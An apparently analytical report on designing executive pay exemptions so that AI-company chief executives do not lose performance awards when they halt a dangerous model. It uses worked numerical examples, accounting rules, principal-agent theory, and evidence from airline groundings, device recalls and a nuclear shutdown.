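The bottom row is higher because the waiver counts as a "modification", meaning a change to the terms of an existing award. With the revenue target, the executive was no longer going to receive the shares, so the company discards the old value and uses the price on the day of the waiver. With the market-value target, the company keeps the original $250 million and adds the value the waiver creates. The award was almost worthless just before the waiver and worth $450 million just after, so the total is about $700 million.

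A later waiver can also cost less than an exemption written at the grant. If the share price had fallen to $300, waiving the revenue target would have produced an expense of $300 million, compared with $400 million for the exemption.

A modification can also inflate the chief executive's reported pay. Under current rules, the company reports the award's value in the year of the grant and any value added by a modification in the year of the change, so reported pay might count much the same shares twice. Under the SEC's November proposal, companies would still use the Topic 718 value for new awards, but WilmerHale notes that they would assume performance at target instead of the most probable result.

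Making an adjustment is generally not a modification if the contract requires it and defines it precisely, but it may well be one if the committee can choose whether to make it. An exemption should therefore provide that the committee "will", rather than "may", exclude the effect of a qualifying halt. Tesla's plan uses "will" in its clause on stock splits and mergers, and is meant to avoid any accounting charge from those adjustments.

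Vague wording can complicate the accounting for an award even if no halt ever happens. For accounting purposes, a grant date normally requires the company and the executive to share an understanding of the award's key terms. If the committee could decide freely what counted as a safety halt and how much revenue to add back, accountants might conclude that this shared understanding didn't exist yet. The company might then have to update the award's value as the share price moved, until the committee decided.

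A general power to waive targets, like the one in Tesla's plan, does not automatically have this effect. Accountants also consider how subjective the power is and how the committee has used it before. An exemption for a market-value target would be harder to define precisely, because someone would have to estimate what the share price would have been without the halt.

### Deciding before or after the halt

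Directors can lawfully write the exemption into the grant or waive the penalty after a halt. They are in a better position if they decide at the time of the grant, because they don't yet know whether there will be a halt or how much the exemption will be worth. After a halt, the example company's committee would know that a waiver would give the chief executive shares worth $450 million. A shareholder could more easily portray the waiver as a favour, even if the directors were independent and had good reasons for it.

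Tax law used to favour deciding in advance too. Until 2018, companies could deduct performance pay above $1 million a year for certain top executives only if they set objective targets beforehand and left the committee no discretion to increase the payout. Congress repealed this deduction in 2017, so a company no longer loses it by waiving a penalty later.

The biggest difference is still that a chief executive can't know in advance how a committee will use its discretion, whereas a clear exemption gives the executive a contractual right to the adjustment. A waiver the executive did not expect comes too late to influence the halt, though it might influence later decisions if other executives came to expect the same treatment.

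The advantage of deciding afterwards is that the committee knows what happened. It can consider whether the danger was serious, whether the executive caused it and whether the halt lasted longer than necessary. Directors who write an exemption in advance have to anticipate these questions and may leave gaps, as Tesla's directors did in the clause on covered events.

A board could combine the two approaches. The award could require the committee to adjust the result for halts that meet a written definition, but let it reduce the payout on a few stated grounds, such as if the executive hid the danger. Those grounds would have to be narrow. Otherwise, the executive again could not predict the result, and the company might again have trouble establishing a grant date.

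A board could amend each existing award agreement now, before any halt. The change might count as a modification, but it would often cost less than a waiver after the halt. For instance, if the company still expected to meet an operating target, the amendment might add little or no expense. The board could also announce how it intends to use its existing waiver power, but this would reassure executives less than a contract would, since a later board could change the policy.

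## How could the exemption be calculated?

An add-back best suits a revenue or profit target. The compensation committee estimates what the halt cost and adds that amount to the actual result. A clock extension, in which the committee gives the executive a later deadline, best suits a market-value target. A board could also remove the halted product from the calculation, compare the company with its competitors, or treat the target as met (deemed achievement).

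| Method | Calculation for a revenue target | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-back | Actual revenue + estimated loss, compared with the target | An estimate of revenue without the halt | The estimate can decide the award |
| Clock extension | Old deadline + length of the halt | The dates of the halt | Growth or luck in the extra time can change the result |
| Removal of the product | Actual revenue − the product's revenue, compared with the target − the product's planned revenue | Planned and actual revenue for each product | Halting one product changes the sales of others |
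| Comparison with competitors | Last year's revenue × (1 + competitors' growth), compared with the target | Competitors' results for the same period | Competitors may gain the customers that the company loses |
| Deemed achievement | The target counts as met if the halt qualifies | Evidence that a qualifying halt took place | The executive receives everything, however large the shortfall |

### Adding back the lost revenue

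The example company took in $48 billion and needed $50 billion. If the committee estimates that the halt reduced revenue by $4 billion, the adjusted revenue is $52 billion and the chief executive receives the 1 million shares. If it estimates $1.5 billion, the adjusted revenue is $49.5 billion and the chief executive receives nothing. At the post-halt share price of $450, the choice between these estimates is worth $450 million to the chief executive.

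The committee only has to decide whether the loss was at least $2 billion, the gap between actual revenue and the target, so it doesn't need an exact figure. That is easy if plausible estimates all fall between $3 billion and $5 billion, but very hard if they range from $1 billion to $4 billion.

Honest people could easily disagree by that much. Suppose the finance department had forecast $4 billion in revenue from the new model during the 90-day halt. Some customers who couldn't buy it might have spent an extra $1.5 billion on the company's older models, and others might have waited and spent $1 billion on the new model later in the year. The $48 billion already includes both amounts, so the company lost only $1.5 billion. Estimating the loss at $4 billion would count the other $2.5 billion twice.

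A sliding scale makes these disagreements less important. Under the scale described earlier, which pays half the shares at $45 billion and all of them at $50 billion, the executive would earn 950,000 shares if the estimated loss were $1.5 billion and the full million if it were $4 billion. The difference is worth $22.5 million instead of $450 million.

For a profit target, the committee would also have to subtract the costs the company avoided. A developer that stops offering a model saves some of the computing power needed to run it. If a halt reduced revenue by $4 billion and costs by $1 billion, the committee should add back $3 billion.

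At least one large company has made a similar adjustment after a safety grounding. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. American Airlines, which had 24 of the aircraft, cancelled about 10,000 flights in the last quarter of that year because of the order (American Airlines, 2020). The grounding cost the airline at least $540 million in 2019, according to *American Settles With Boeing for Massive Income Hit From the 737 Max* (Schlangenstein, 2020).

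Executive bonuses at American Airlines depended on pre-tax income, which the airline adjusted to account for a confidential settlement with Boeing over the year's losses. According to the *2020 Proxy Statement* (2020), the adjusted income was $3.7 billion against a target of $5 billion, so the executives received 66.8% of their target bonuses. The airline did not disclose the size of the adjustment.

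On American's bonus scale, each extra $100 million of income between $3 billion and $5 billion raised the bonus by 2.5% of its target. If American had added back the full $540 million, the bonus would have risen by 13.5% of its target, or about $178,000 for the airline's president.

An AI developer would probably find the loss harder to estimate than an airline would. An airline knows which flights it cancelled and what similar flights usually earn, but an unreleased model has no sales record. American could also refer to a sum Boeing had agreed to pay, although a settlement reflects bargaining as well as losses. A developer that halts its own model usually has no supplier to settle with.

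### Extending the deadline

A clock extension works well for cumulative targets measured over several years, because the committee needs to know only when the halt began and ended and doesn't have to estimate what the company would otherwise have achieved. Elon Musk, for example, has until 3 September 2035 to meet the targets in his Tesla award, which include delivering 1 million robots. If Tesla stopped delivering robots for 90 days, an equal extension would move his deadline for that target to 2 December 2035.

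The extension may have to be longer than the halt if the target uses an average or a rolling total. Tesla measures its driving-software subscriptions and robotaxis as daily averages over three consecutive months, so a halt in the third month could lower the average for all three. It measures profit over four consecutive quarters. A halt that reduced profit in one quarter would lower every total that included that quarter, and the first unaffected total would come a year later. With only 90 extra days, Musk might never get a four-quarter period without the halt in it.

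An annual revenue target needs a different approach. If the example company counted another 90 days of revenue, it would be comparing 15 months of sales with a 12-month target. A company on track for $44 billion could lose $4 billion to the halt and still meet the target, because the extra 90 days would bring in almost $11 billion.

The committee could instead count the first 90 days of the following year in place of the 90-day halt. Without a halt, the example company would have taken in about $12.8 billion in 90 days. It took in $8.8 billion during the halt and $39.2 billion in the rest of the year. If sales return to their old rate, the replacement days add $12.8 billion to the $39.2 billion, and the total is $52 billion, the same as with a $4 billion add-back.

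But AI developers may be growing quickly. If the company's sales were 25% higher in the new year, the replacement days would add $16 billion and bring the total to about $55 billion, more than it would have earned without a halt. The executive would then get credit for growth that should count toward the next year's target. The total could instead be too low if customers had moved to a competitor and were slow to return.

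### Removing the halted product

A board could leave the halted product out of both the target and the result. Suppose the $50 billion target assumed $45 billion from older products and $5 billion from the new model. The older products brought in $47 billion, and the new model brought in only $1 billion because of the halt. Without the new model, the company meets its $45 billion target with $47 billion of revenue.

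This avoids estimating what the new model would have sold, but it requires a budget for each product, which the board would have to approve before the year began. It also works badly when products affect one another's sales. If $2.5 billion of the older products' revenue came from customers who wanted the new model, those products would have earned only $44.5 billion without the halt and missed the reduced target. Conversely, halting a company's best model could drive customers away from its other products, and removing the model from the calculation would not make up for those lost sales.

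Musk's award has a similar adjustment for when Tesla spins off a business. If the business earned more than $2 billion in adjusted EBITDA over its last four quarters, Tesla lowers each remaining profit target by the amount the business earned. Spinning off a business that earned $6 billion would therefore reduce the $50 billion target to $44 billion. If the spin-off is large enough, Tesla also lowers the remaining market-value targets by its value.

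A board could use the same calculation for a product that had been on sale for at least a year, because the company would already have recorded its profits. The calculation would not help with a new model that had no earlier profits. A halted product may return to sale, unlike a business that has left the company, so the board would need to say when to count the product again. A halt to training may leave no current product to remove from the calculation.

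### Comparing the company with its competitors

A committee can use competitors' results to help estimate what the company's revenue would have been without the halt. Suppose the example company took in $40 billion the previous year, and its competitors' combined revenue then rose by 28%. If the company had grown as fast, it would have taken in $51.2 billion and met its target.

The estimate could be too high if the halt helped the competitors. If $4 billion of their revenue came from customers who left the example company, the competitors would have grown by only 24% without the halt, and the estimate for the example company would fall to $49.6 billion, below the target. The committee would also need competitors' AI revenue for the same months, which private companies may not publish and large listed companies may combine with other sales.

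Some companies set targets relative to competitors' performance from the start. In 2019, American Airlines granted its executives shares that depended on how its profit margin over three years compared with the average of six other airlines. It would then increase or reduce the number of shares by up to 25% based on its rank for shareholder return.

Such a target gives some protection when a safety problem affects the whole industry. Southwest, one of the six airlines, also flew the 737 MAX and estimated in its *4th Quarter 2019 Financial Results* that the groundings had cut its operating income by $828 million. This lowered the average that American had to match. But if an AI developer halted alone, its results would fall while its competitors' results held steady or improved. Sundar Pichai's award at Alphabet has the same weakness.

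### Treating the target as met

Deemed achievement, which treats a missed target as met, is the simplest method because the committee doesn't have to calculate a loss. Tesla's clause on outside events uses it for product targets.

The example chief executive would receive all 1 million shares whether revenue was $48 billion or $30 billion. After a short halt, a company would have to pay the whole award even if it had been heading for $49 billion and would have missed the target anyway.

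A minimum result would limit this. The board could treat the $50 billion target as met only if revenue reached at least 90% of it, or $45 billion. If each day of the halt cost about $44 million, the chief executive would still lose the award suddenly, but after about 157 days instead of 45 days with no exemption.

### Why a market-value target is different

Suppose the example chief executive's award depended on the company being worth $550 billion at the end of the year, instead of on revenue. The company was worth $500 billion before the halt and $450 billion afterwards, a fall of 10%. Over the same period, its competitors' shares fell by 4%.

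To estimate how much of the fall was specific to the company, the committee could subtract the part that the wider market would explain:

Company-specific fall = company's fall − (sensitivity × competitors' fall)

Sensitivity is the percentage the company's shares usually move when competitors' shares move by 1%. If it is 1, the company-specific fall is 10% − 4% = 6%, or $30 billion of the original $500 billion, so the adjusted value is $480 billion. If it is 1.5, the company-specific fall is 10% − 6% = 4%, or $20 billion, and the adjusted value is $470 billion.

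The company misses the target either way. Even if the committee blamed the halt for the entire fall and added back all $50 billion, the company would be worth only $500 billion. It had not reached $550 billion before the halt, and an add-back doesn't include growth that hadn't happened yet.

The estimate would also be unreliable. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, so investors do not yet have years of prices to calculate the shares' sensitivity. Competitors' shares may also react to the halt, rising if investors expect those companies to win customers or falling if investors suspect their models have the same flaw.

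An even more serious problem is that investors learn about a danger from a halt. When the company announces the halt, they learn that the company will lose sales for a while. They also learn that the model can do something harmful, that the repair may be expensive and that lawsuits or new regulation may follow. The share price reacts to all of this at once.

Suppose $20 billion of the $30 billion company-specific fall reflects the danger and $10 billion reflects the decision to halt. The committee should add back only the $10 billion, giving an adjusted value of $460 billion. Adding back the full $30 billion would partly protect the chief executive from the consequences of developing a dangerous model. But the price shows only the total fall, so the committee has no reliable way to separate the two amounts. The halt may even have avoided a larger fall by preventing an accident.

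A clock extension avoids these estimates. With 90 more days, the chief executive would have until 31 March to bring the company's value to $550 billion, and would receive the shares only if it reached that value. If investors were worried mainly about the lost sales, the share price might recover once the model was back on sale. But if they believed the danger had permanently damaged the business, the price would probably stay low and the award would lapse.

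But ninety days might be too short. From $450 billion, the company's value would have to rise 22% to reach the target, compared with 10% before the halt. Investors might want to see several months of sales before trusting the model again. And if the award used a six-month average, as Tesla's does, the low prices would stay in the average for six months. A longer extension would give the company time to recover, but it would also give the chief executive a better chance of benefiting from a general rise in share prices.

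### Using a forecast made before the halt

A forecast made before anyone knew about the danger could limit arguments over an add-back. The committee would not have to rely entirely on an estimate made after the halt, when everyone could see how large an add-back the chief executive needed to meet the target.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) recommends a forecast that might be used to calculate the exemption. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, wants boards, before approving a launch, to ask the chief financial officer to model how a 90-day delay would affect cash, computing bills, obligations to customers, guidance to investors, and compensation. The forecast is meant to show whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards. Sharma describes the 90 days as "a stress test, not a universal standard".

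A compensation committee could use the forecast to adjust pay, though Sharma does not propose this. Suppose that in April, before the example company discovers the danger, its finance chief forecasts that a 90-day delay would reduce the year's revenue by $3.6 billion. After the halt, the committee could cap the amount it adds back at that figure. Even if someone then estimated the loss at $4 billion, the committee would add back only $3.6 billion, bringing adjusted revenue to $51.6 billion, which still meets the target.

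The finance chief should model several lengths of delay, because the loss may not grow evenly. Customers might wait for a month and then start signing contracts with competitors. A forecast might show a loss of $0.8 billion after 30 days, $3.6 billion after 90 days and $9 billion after 180 days. For a 60-day halt, the committee could use the midpoint between the 30-day and 90-day figures, $2.2 billion.

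Forecasts also become outdated. If the company had sold only 90% of what it planned in the months before the halt, the committee could reduce the forecast loss by 10%, from $3.6 billion to $3.24 billion. It should also check whether the plan was realistic. Southwest Airlines had expected to have 75 MAX aircraft by the end of 2019 but had only 34. Southwest could compare its delivery plan with what happened, but an AI developer may have to guess how many customers would have bought a new model.

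When preparing a forecast for cash planning, a finance chief has some reason not to exaggerate the cost of a delay, because exaggerating it could lead the board to insist on holding more cash or ask whether the company depends too heavily on the launch. But if the same forecast could also protect executives' shares, the finance chief might have a personal reason to exaggerate the cost.

### A model clause

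A board could combine a forecast with an add-back for revenue targets, and use a clock extension for market-value targets. The award agreement might say:

> If a qualifying halt reduces revenue in the performance year, the committee will add the halt loss to reported revenue before it tests the revenue target, even if the halt began in an earlier year. The halt loss is the lower of (a) the loss in the delay forecast for a halt of the same length and (b) the committee's estimate of the revenue that the company lost, excluding sales that moved to the company's other products or to later in the same year. The delay forecast is the latest one that the board received before the company discovered the risk that led to the halt. If there is no forecast, the halt loss is zero. The halt loss may not exceed 10% of the revenue target. For a market-value target, the committee will extend the deadline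 by the length of the halt plus six months, but will not adjust the company's value. Shares that vest because of this clause will not vest until the company has published its reported revenue, any halt loss, any new deadline and the reasons for the adjustment.

Part 1 uses "will" to make the adjustment mandatory. A separate definition would have to specify which halts qualify. The sentence about earlier years covers halts to training, which may not affect sales until much later. For example, a developer that stopped a training run in October might not lose revenue until the following spring, when it had planned to release the model.

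Part 2 would produce adjusted revenue of $51.6 billion if the forecast was $3.6 billion and the later estimate was $4 billion. If the later estimate was only $1.5 billion, adjusted revenue would be $49.5 billion and the award would lapse. The forecast therefore protects shareholders from a high estimate but does not protect the executive from a low one. A board that cared most about certainty for the executive could use the forecast alone. This would sometimes excuse a loss that the company had not suffered, but the executive would know the size of the adjustment before ordering the halt. The committee would also have less to decide, which might avoid some of the accounting problems that vague terms can cause.

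Part 3 gives executives a reason to prepare a forecast for every important launch or training run, and to keep it up to date after launch. It could be harsh on them if a danger appeared in an old product that nobody had thought to include in a forecast. The board might also have to settle a dispute about when the company discovered the risk, since an engineer may notice something strange weeks before anyone recognises it as dangerous.

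The limit in part 4 is $5 billion in the example, so it would not affect a halt that cost $4 billion. The limit would stop the committee from certifying that a target had been met when revenue had fallen far below it. The 10% figure is an illustration, and a company that earned most of its revenue from one model might need a higher limit. With a low limit, an executive who halted for as long as a very serious danger required could still lose the award.

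Part 5 would move the example company's deadline from 31 December to 30 September. The additional six months would give investors time to see the product back on sale and let the low prices from the halt drop out of a six-month average. The executive would still have to reach the original $550 billion.

Part 6 lets the shares vest only after the company publishes the calculation, because shareholders are not parties to the award agreement and might be unable to enforce a promise to publish. The executive would therefore want the company to publish promptly. This condition would matter most at SpaceX and Anthropic if the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal to reduce pay disclosure.

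## Would the exemption make an executive more willing to halt?

The exemption would probably make an executive more willing to halt, especially one whose award is large compared with the shares they already own. It would make much less difference to a founder with a huge shareholding. It would also weaken the executive's reason to prevent the dangers that lead to halts, unless the board dealt with careless safety work separately. These conclusions rest mainly on arithmetic and economic theory. The closest evidence comes from medical device recalls and concerns the shares that chief executives own, not their pay targets.

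### How much of the loss the exemption removes

In the example, the exemption reduces the chief executive's loss from $600 million to $150 million, which removes 75% of it.

If the executive had owned 20 million shares before the halt instead of 2 million, the loss would be $1.5 billion without the exemption and $1.05 billion with it, a reduction of only 30%. For an all-or-nothing award that the executive would otherwise have earned, the general formula is:

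Share of loss removed = (A × P₁) ÷ [S × (P₀ − P₁) + A × P₀]

A is the number of shares in the award, S is the number the executive already owns, P₀ is the share price without the halt and P₁ is the price after it. The table applies the formula to an award of 1 million shares.

| Shares already owned | Loss removed if the price falls 10% | Loss removed if the price falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 75% | 44% |
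| 20 million | 30% | 10% |
| 240 million | 4% | 1% |

The bottom row represents a founder who owns almost a quarter of the example company. The right-hand column is discouraging for the proposal. Investors may react most strongly to a halt when the danger is most serious, which is when the exemption removes the smallest part of the executive's loss.

The figures also assume that the executive is certain of getting the exemption. If the executive in the original example saw only a 60% chance that the committee would accept the halt and add back enough revenue, the expected loss would be $330 million instead of $150 million.

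### When halting pays

Whether the executive halts depends on the possible cost of carrying on as well as the loss from halting. Suppose that releasing the new model could cause an accident that cuts the share price to $250 and makes the company miss its revenue target, and that a halt would prevent the accident. The accident would cost the chief executive $1 billion, half on the 2 million shares and half on the award.

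An executive who cared only about money would halt if the expected loss from carrying on exceeded the loss from halting. The chance of an accident would have to be above 60% ($600 million ÷ $1 billion) without the exemption, but only above 15% with it. An ordinary shareholder, who loses $50 a share from the halt and $250 from the accident, would want a halt if the chance were above 20%.

So if the chance of an accident were 40%, shareholders would want a halt and the executive would lose money by ordering one. The exemption would correct this and even make the executive slightly more cautious than shareholders, since an accident would still destroy the award but a halt would not. People outside the company might want a halt at a much lower risk than 20%, because the share price might not reflect all the harm they would suffer.

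The executive with 20 million shares benefits financially from halting when the risk is above 27% without the exemption, and above 19% with it. This executive has more to lose from a halt, but also far more to lose from an accident. The exemption changes little here, partly because the executive already sees the choice much as other shareholders do.

The exemption would also affect how long a halt lasts. The example chief executive loses the award, worth $450 million at the post-halt share price, if the halt lasts more than 45 days. That gives the executive a financial reason to declare the model safe by day 45. If the exemption covered the whole halt, a 46th day would cost the executive about as much as the 45th.

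### Why theory supports only part of the exemption

Economists study such problems with models in which a "principal", such as a board, hires an "agent", such as a chief executive, whose effort the principal can't observe. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when the principal should base pay on anything besides the final result. The answer was that extra information is worth using if, and only if, it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result alone does not. (This leaves aside the cost of collecting the information.)

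In the model, x is the result, a is the agent's effort and y is the extra information. The information is worthless if the joint probability of x and y can be split into two parts, only one of which depends on effort:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Once the principal knows x, learning y reveals nothing more about a. Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine may break because of a part the repairman maintains or a part beyond his control. If the owner can tell which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more, for the same running time, when the failure was outside his control. Holmstrom applies the same reasoning to farm workers who lose their crop to a natural disaster.

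A board can usually learn something from a revenue shortfall about how well the chief executive ran the company. It learns much less if a halt caused the shortfall, so the committee should take the halt into account. Holmstrom stated the rule in a Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016): "Information that is not informative should be excluded".

But unlike bad weather, a halt is partly within the executive's control. The executive decides whether to order it, and their earlier work on safety affects whether the company needs one. If the company rushed its testing or ignored warnings, the danger that prompts the halt is evidence of poor work.

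Holmstrom's analysis of accident insurance is a better guide to this part of the problem. A careful driver has fewer accidents, so the best policy leaves the driver to pay a deductible. A deductible alone is best if care affects only the chance of an accident, not its size, and the insurer is indifferent to risk. By analogy, a board might let only 900,000 of the 1 million shares vest after a halt, which would raise the chief executive's loss from $150 million to $195 million.

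The analogy has a weakness, which Holmstrom touches on in a footnote: the contract has to change if the insurer learns of a loss only when the insured person reports it. An executive who discovers a danger can keep quiet and carry on, and a large deductible would be a reason to do so. It would be better for the board to reduce the award whenever careless work caused a serious danger, whether or not the executive halted. The executive would then pay for the carelessness and not for the halt. (Not perfectly, since a halt makes it more likely that someone will investigate.)

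Without some such reduction, the exemption weakens the executive's incentive to prevent dangers. An executive who would lose $600 million by halting gains the same amount by preventing a danger that would lead to a halt. The exemption cuts both figures to $150 million. The effect is smaller for dangers that the executive would have ignored without the exemption. If the chance of an accident were 30%, for instance, an executive without the exemption would carry on and face an expected loss of $300 million, so the exemption would halve the reward for prevention instead of cutting it by three-quarters.

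### What the revenue target does on ordinary days

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended the theory to agents with several duties. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The teacher may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the school can't measure. In their model, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to:

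Value of extra measured work − (value of extra unmeasured work × amount of unmeasured work displaced)

Holmstrom and Milgrom then reduce the reward further if the measure is unreliable and the agent dislikes risk. Suppose an extra hour of the chief executive's attention is worth $1 million when spent on sales and $3 million when spent on safety, and each extra hour on sales displaces half an hour on safety. An extra hour on sales then gains $1 million but loses $1.5 million, so the board shouldn't reward sales at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best even for an agent who doesn't mind risk, if essential work can't be measured.

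They point out that a principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing what the agent gives up to do it. The exemption does the second, so the board doesn't need to measure caution. But it helps only after someone has found a danger. Until then, the revenue target still draws the executive's attention from testing to sales, and an executive who doesn't look hard for dangers will rarely need the exemption.

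### Executives who are just short of a target

An executive whose company is slightly behind its target has a reason to gamble, which the exemption doesn't change. Suppose the example company is heading for revenue of $49 billion, $1 billion below its target. Releasing a model before its tests are finished would add $2 billion, but it would also create a 30% chance of the accident that cuts the share price to $250.

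If the executive waits, the award lapses and the 2 million shares are worth $1 billion. If the executive releases the model, there is a 70% chance of holding 3 million shares worth $1.5 billion and a 30% chance of holding 2 million worth $500 million, for an average of $1.2 billion. On average, releasing the model gains the executive $200 million, while the risk of an accident loses an ordinary shareholder 15%, ignoring any rise in the share price from the extra sales. The award would have lapsed if the executive had waited, so an accident can't leave the executive with less from the award than waiting would.

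The exemption wouldn't discourage this gamble. The company's plan never included the early release, so waiting causes no loss against the plan and the committee has nothing to add back. A sliding scale would work better. Under the one described earlier, the executive would receive 900,000 shares if revenue were $49 billion. Waiting would then be worth $1.45 billion and gambling still only $1.2 billion, assuming the accident pushed revenue below $45 billion, where the scale pays nothing.

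*Swinging for the Fences* (Larcker, Seru and Tayan, 2026), a Stanford study, examined 40 share awards that 28 chief executives received between 2016 and 2022 in packages worth at least $100 million. About 63% of the awards had performance conditions, which generally required extremely high share prices or operating results. Larcker and his colleagues expect incentives to "spike near thresholds" and suggest that an executive who doubts that ordinary results will be enough may rationally seek risk. They also warn that the incentive may collapse once the executive decides the highest targets are out of reach.

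Their figures suggest that executives often find themselves in that position. Among completed awards, the median chief executive received only 25% of the value the company had originally expected, and five of 16 received nothing. Only 13 of the 40 awards coincided with the company's shares beating the S&P 500. Sundar Pichai did much better at Alphabet, where his 2019 performance shares, originally expected to be worth $121 million, were worth $311 million when they vested.

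The study measured payouts and share prices, but not the risks executives took. It notes that boards may choose such awards for companies that are already risky, so the poor returns don't show that the awards caused reckless decisions.

There is better evidence that targets change what companies do. In *Compensation goals and firm performance*, Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017) found that far more companies narrowly beat their executives' pay goals than narrowly missed them. If chance alone decided the results, the two groups should be about the same size. The sample covered 750 large companies over 15 years, according to Washington University. In a working version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues (2015) reported that companies that just exceeded goals for earnings per share spent less on research and development and had unusually high accruals, which are accounting adjustments that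 can make profits look higher.

An executive who will cut research to reach a target might well resist a safety halt for the same reason, though the study did not cover halts. In the study, chief executives who missed their targets were also more likely to be forced out. The exemption may not remove that risk, because a board that excuses a missed target when it sets pay could still dismiss the executive for the poor results.

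### Evidence from recalls and a nuclear shutdown

Recalls of medical devices resemble safety halts because American companies, not the regulator, usually decide whether and when to start one. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,144 recalls by 50 listed companies from 2002 to 2015. Companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes took longer to recall faulty devices, and the difference was greater when the defect was severe. A co-author told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a "2% increase in the percentage of shares owned by the CEO" was associated with a 26-day delay.

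The exemption leaves this kind of loss in place, so an executive with many shares might still delay a halt. The finding also casts doubt on the earlier arithmetic, in which a large shareholding brought the executive's interests close to those of other investors. In the recall study, waiting another three weeks nearly doubled the average fall in share price attributable to the recall. Chief executives with large stakes therefore had a strong financial reason to act quickly, but their companies acted slowly. Perhaps the executives hoped that the defect would turn out to be minor, or gave too much weight to the immediate loss. If AI executives think the same way, removing 75% of the loss on paper might change their decisions by much more or much less than the arithmetic implies.

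The study can't prove that chief executives' stock ownership caused the delays. The results held up when the researchers compared similar companies and tested whether slow recalls might explain ownership instead, but companies whose chief executives own a lot of stock may differ from others in ways that nobody measured.

According to a summary by NC State, *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in stock options were more likely to have product recalls, and that the link was weaker for founders and for chief executives with long tenures. This bears on prevention more than on halting. A high number of recalls may mean that a company's products are often dangerous or that its managers are quick to recall them.

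One nuclear case connects pay with a delayed shutdown more directly. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a report critical of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that in late 2001 the commission's staff prepared to order the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to close by 31 December for safety reasons. The staff then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. After the plant shut down, its operator found extensive corrosion on the reactor vessel head, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

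A review by the plant's operator, FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), concluded that the plant accepted degraded conditions because management had established a focus on production. It noted that the bonus scheme "rewards production more than safety at senior levels", and the company planned to change the scheme. But the review listed the bonuses under other observations rather than root causes, so it doesn't establish that managers would have shut the reactor down earlier if their pay had been different.

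None of these studies compared executives with and without an exemption. They make it plausible that money influences safety decisions, but they don't show how many more halts an exemption would produce.

### How other pay designs compare

The table applies the same example to the main alternatives. In each case the chief executive already owns 2 million shares, the halt lowers the share price to $450 and an accident would lower it to $250.

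| Design | Executive's loss from a halt | Halting pays if the chance of an accident is above | Incentive to prevent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue award without an exemption | $600 million | 60% | Strong, but the revenue target draws attention away from safety |
| Revenue award with an exemption | $150 million | 15% | Weaker, unless careless work reduces the award |
| 1 million time-vested shares | $150 million | 20% | In line with shareholders' interests |
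| Revenue award with a safety condition | $600 million | 60% | Stronger, especially for accidents that come late |
| Half the award for a justified halt | $375 million | 37.5% | Between the first two designs |
| Halt decided by someone without a performance award | $600 million | Depends on that person's judgement | The same as in the first design |

**Time-vested shares** give the chief executive the same 20% threshold as shareholders, and the committee doesn't have to estimate lost revenue or decide whether a halt qualifies. They also remove the temptation to gamble just below a target. But the executive gets the shares even after a mediocre year, and because they increase the executive's holding, the recall study gives some reason to worry that they could slow a halt.

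**A safety condition** would cancel the whole award after a serious accident, even if the company met its revenue target. In the example, this doesn't affect the decision to halt, because the executive would lose the award after an accident anyway. The condition matters more if the accident would happen after the shares had vested. Without it, the executive would then lose only $750 million, through the share price, and would gain from halting only if the chance of an accident were above 80%. A condition that kept the shares at risk for long enough would bring this threshold back to 60%. To lower it further, the board would have to reduce what the executive loses by halting, and adding an exemption would bring the threshold down to 15%. The board would also have to make clear that a halt doesn't itself count as a safety failure, since otherwise the executive could lose the award for halting.

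**A payment for a justified halt** follows a model in *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997). In the model, an agent works on a project, privately learns how likely it is to succeed and reports this to the principal, who can cancel it. Under the best contract, an agent who warns of failure earns less than one whose project succeeds, but more than one whose project fails without warning. Paying half the award would fit this pattern. The full exemption is more generous, since the executive receives as many shares as for meeting the target.

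Levitt and Snyder also identify the main drawback of such payments. Once the principal cancels a project, nobody can see how it would have turned out, so it is harder to tell whether the agent worked hard. They conclude that the principal does best by promising to let some projects continue even though they are likely to lose money. A board shouldn't apply that advice to a dangerous AI system, because the principal bears the loss from a bad project in their model, whereas an AI accident could harm people who have no say in the contract.

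Levitt and Snyder's model fits people below the chief executive particularly well. A head of research, for example, may learn of a danger first and have to decide whether to report it. Levitt and Snyder note that someone whose pay doesn't depend on the report has no financial reason to hide bad news, which is an argument for paying such people in time-vested shares.

The board could **give the decision to someone else**, leaving revenue to the chief executive and letting a safety officer on a fixed salary order halts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work supports this split. They found that an employer should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one person and the easiest to another. The officer would lose no pay by ordering a halt, even an unnecessary one, so the board would have to rely on the officer's judgement.

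Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that the principal could divide the tasks freely. At an AI company, the chief executive would probably still control the testing budget and much of the information the officer needed. The chief executive would also still lose $600 million if the officer ordered a halt, which would be a strong reason to withhold bad news or pressure the officer. Extending the exemption to halts ordered by the officer would cut that loss to $150 million.

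## What happened when other industries excluded safety shutdowns from performance measures?

Utility regulators in some American states excluded certain reactor shutdowns from the measures that determined a power company's revenue. They usually decided case by case and could still make the company pay if it was to blame. Electric utilities in California, which cut power on purpose to prevent wildfires, have pay goals that reward limiting the disruption. American Airlines adjusted its executives' bonuses after the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, but only to reflect a settlement with Boeing. The evidence of how these organisations changed their measures is much stronger than the evidence of any effect on safety.

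| Shutdown | Who stopped operations | Known cost | Treatment in the performance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Nuclear One reactors, 1980s | The utility, sometimes on federal orders | $130 million in penalties from 1980 to 1987, for all causes | No allowance for ordered shutdowns |
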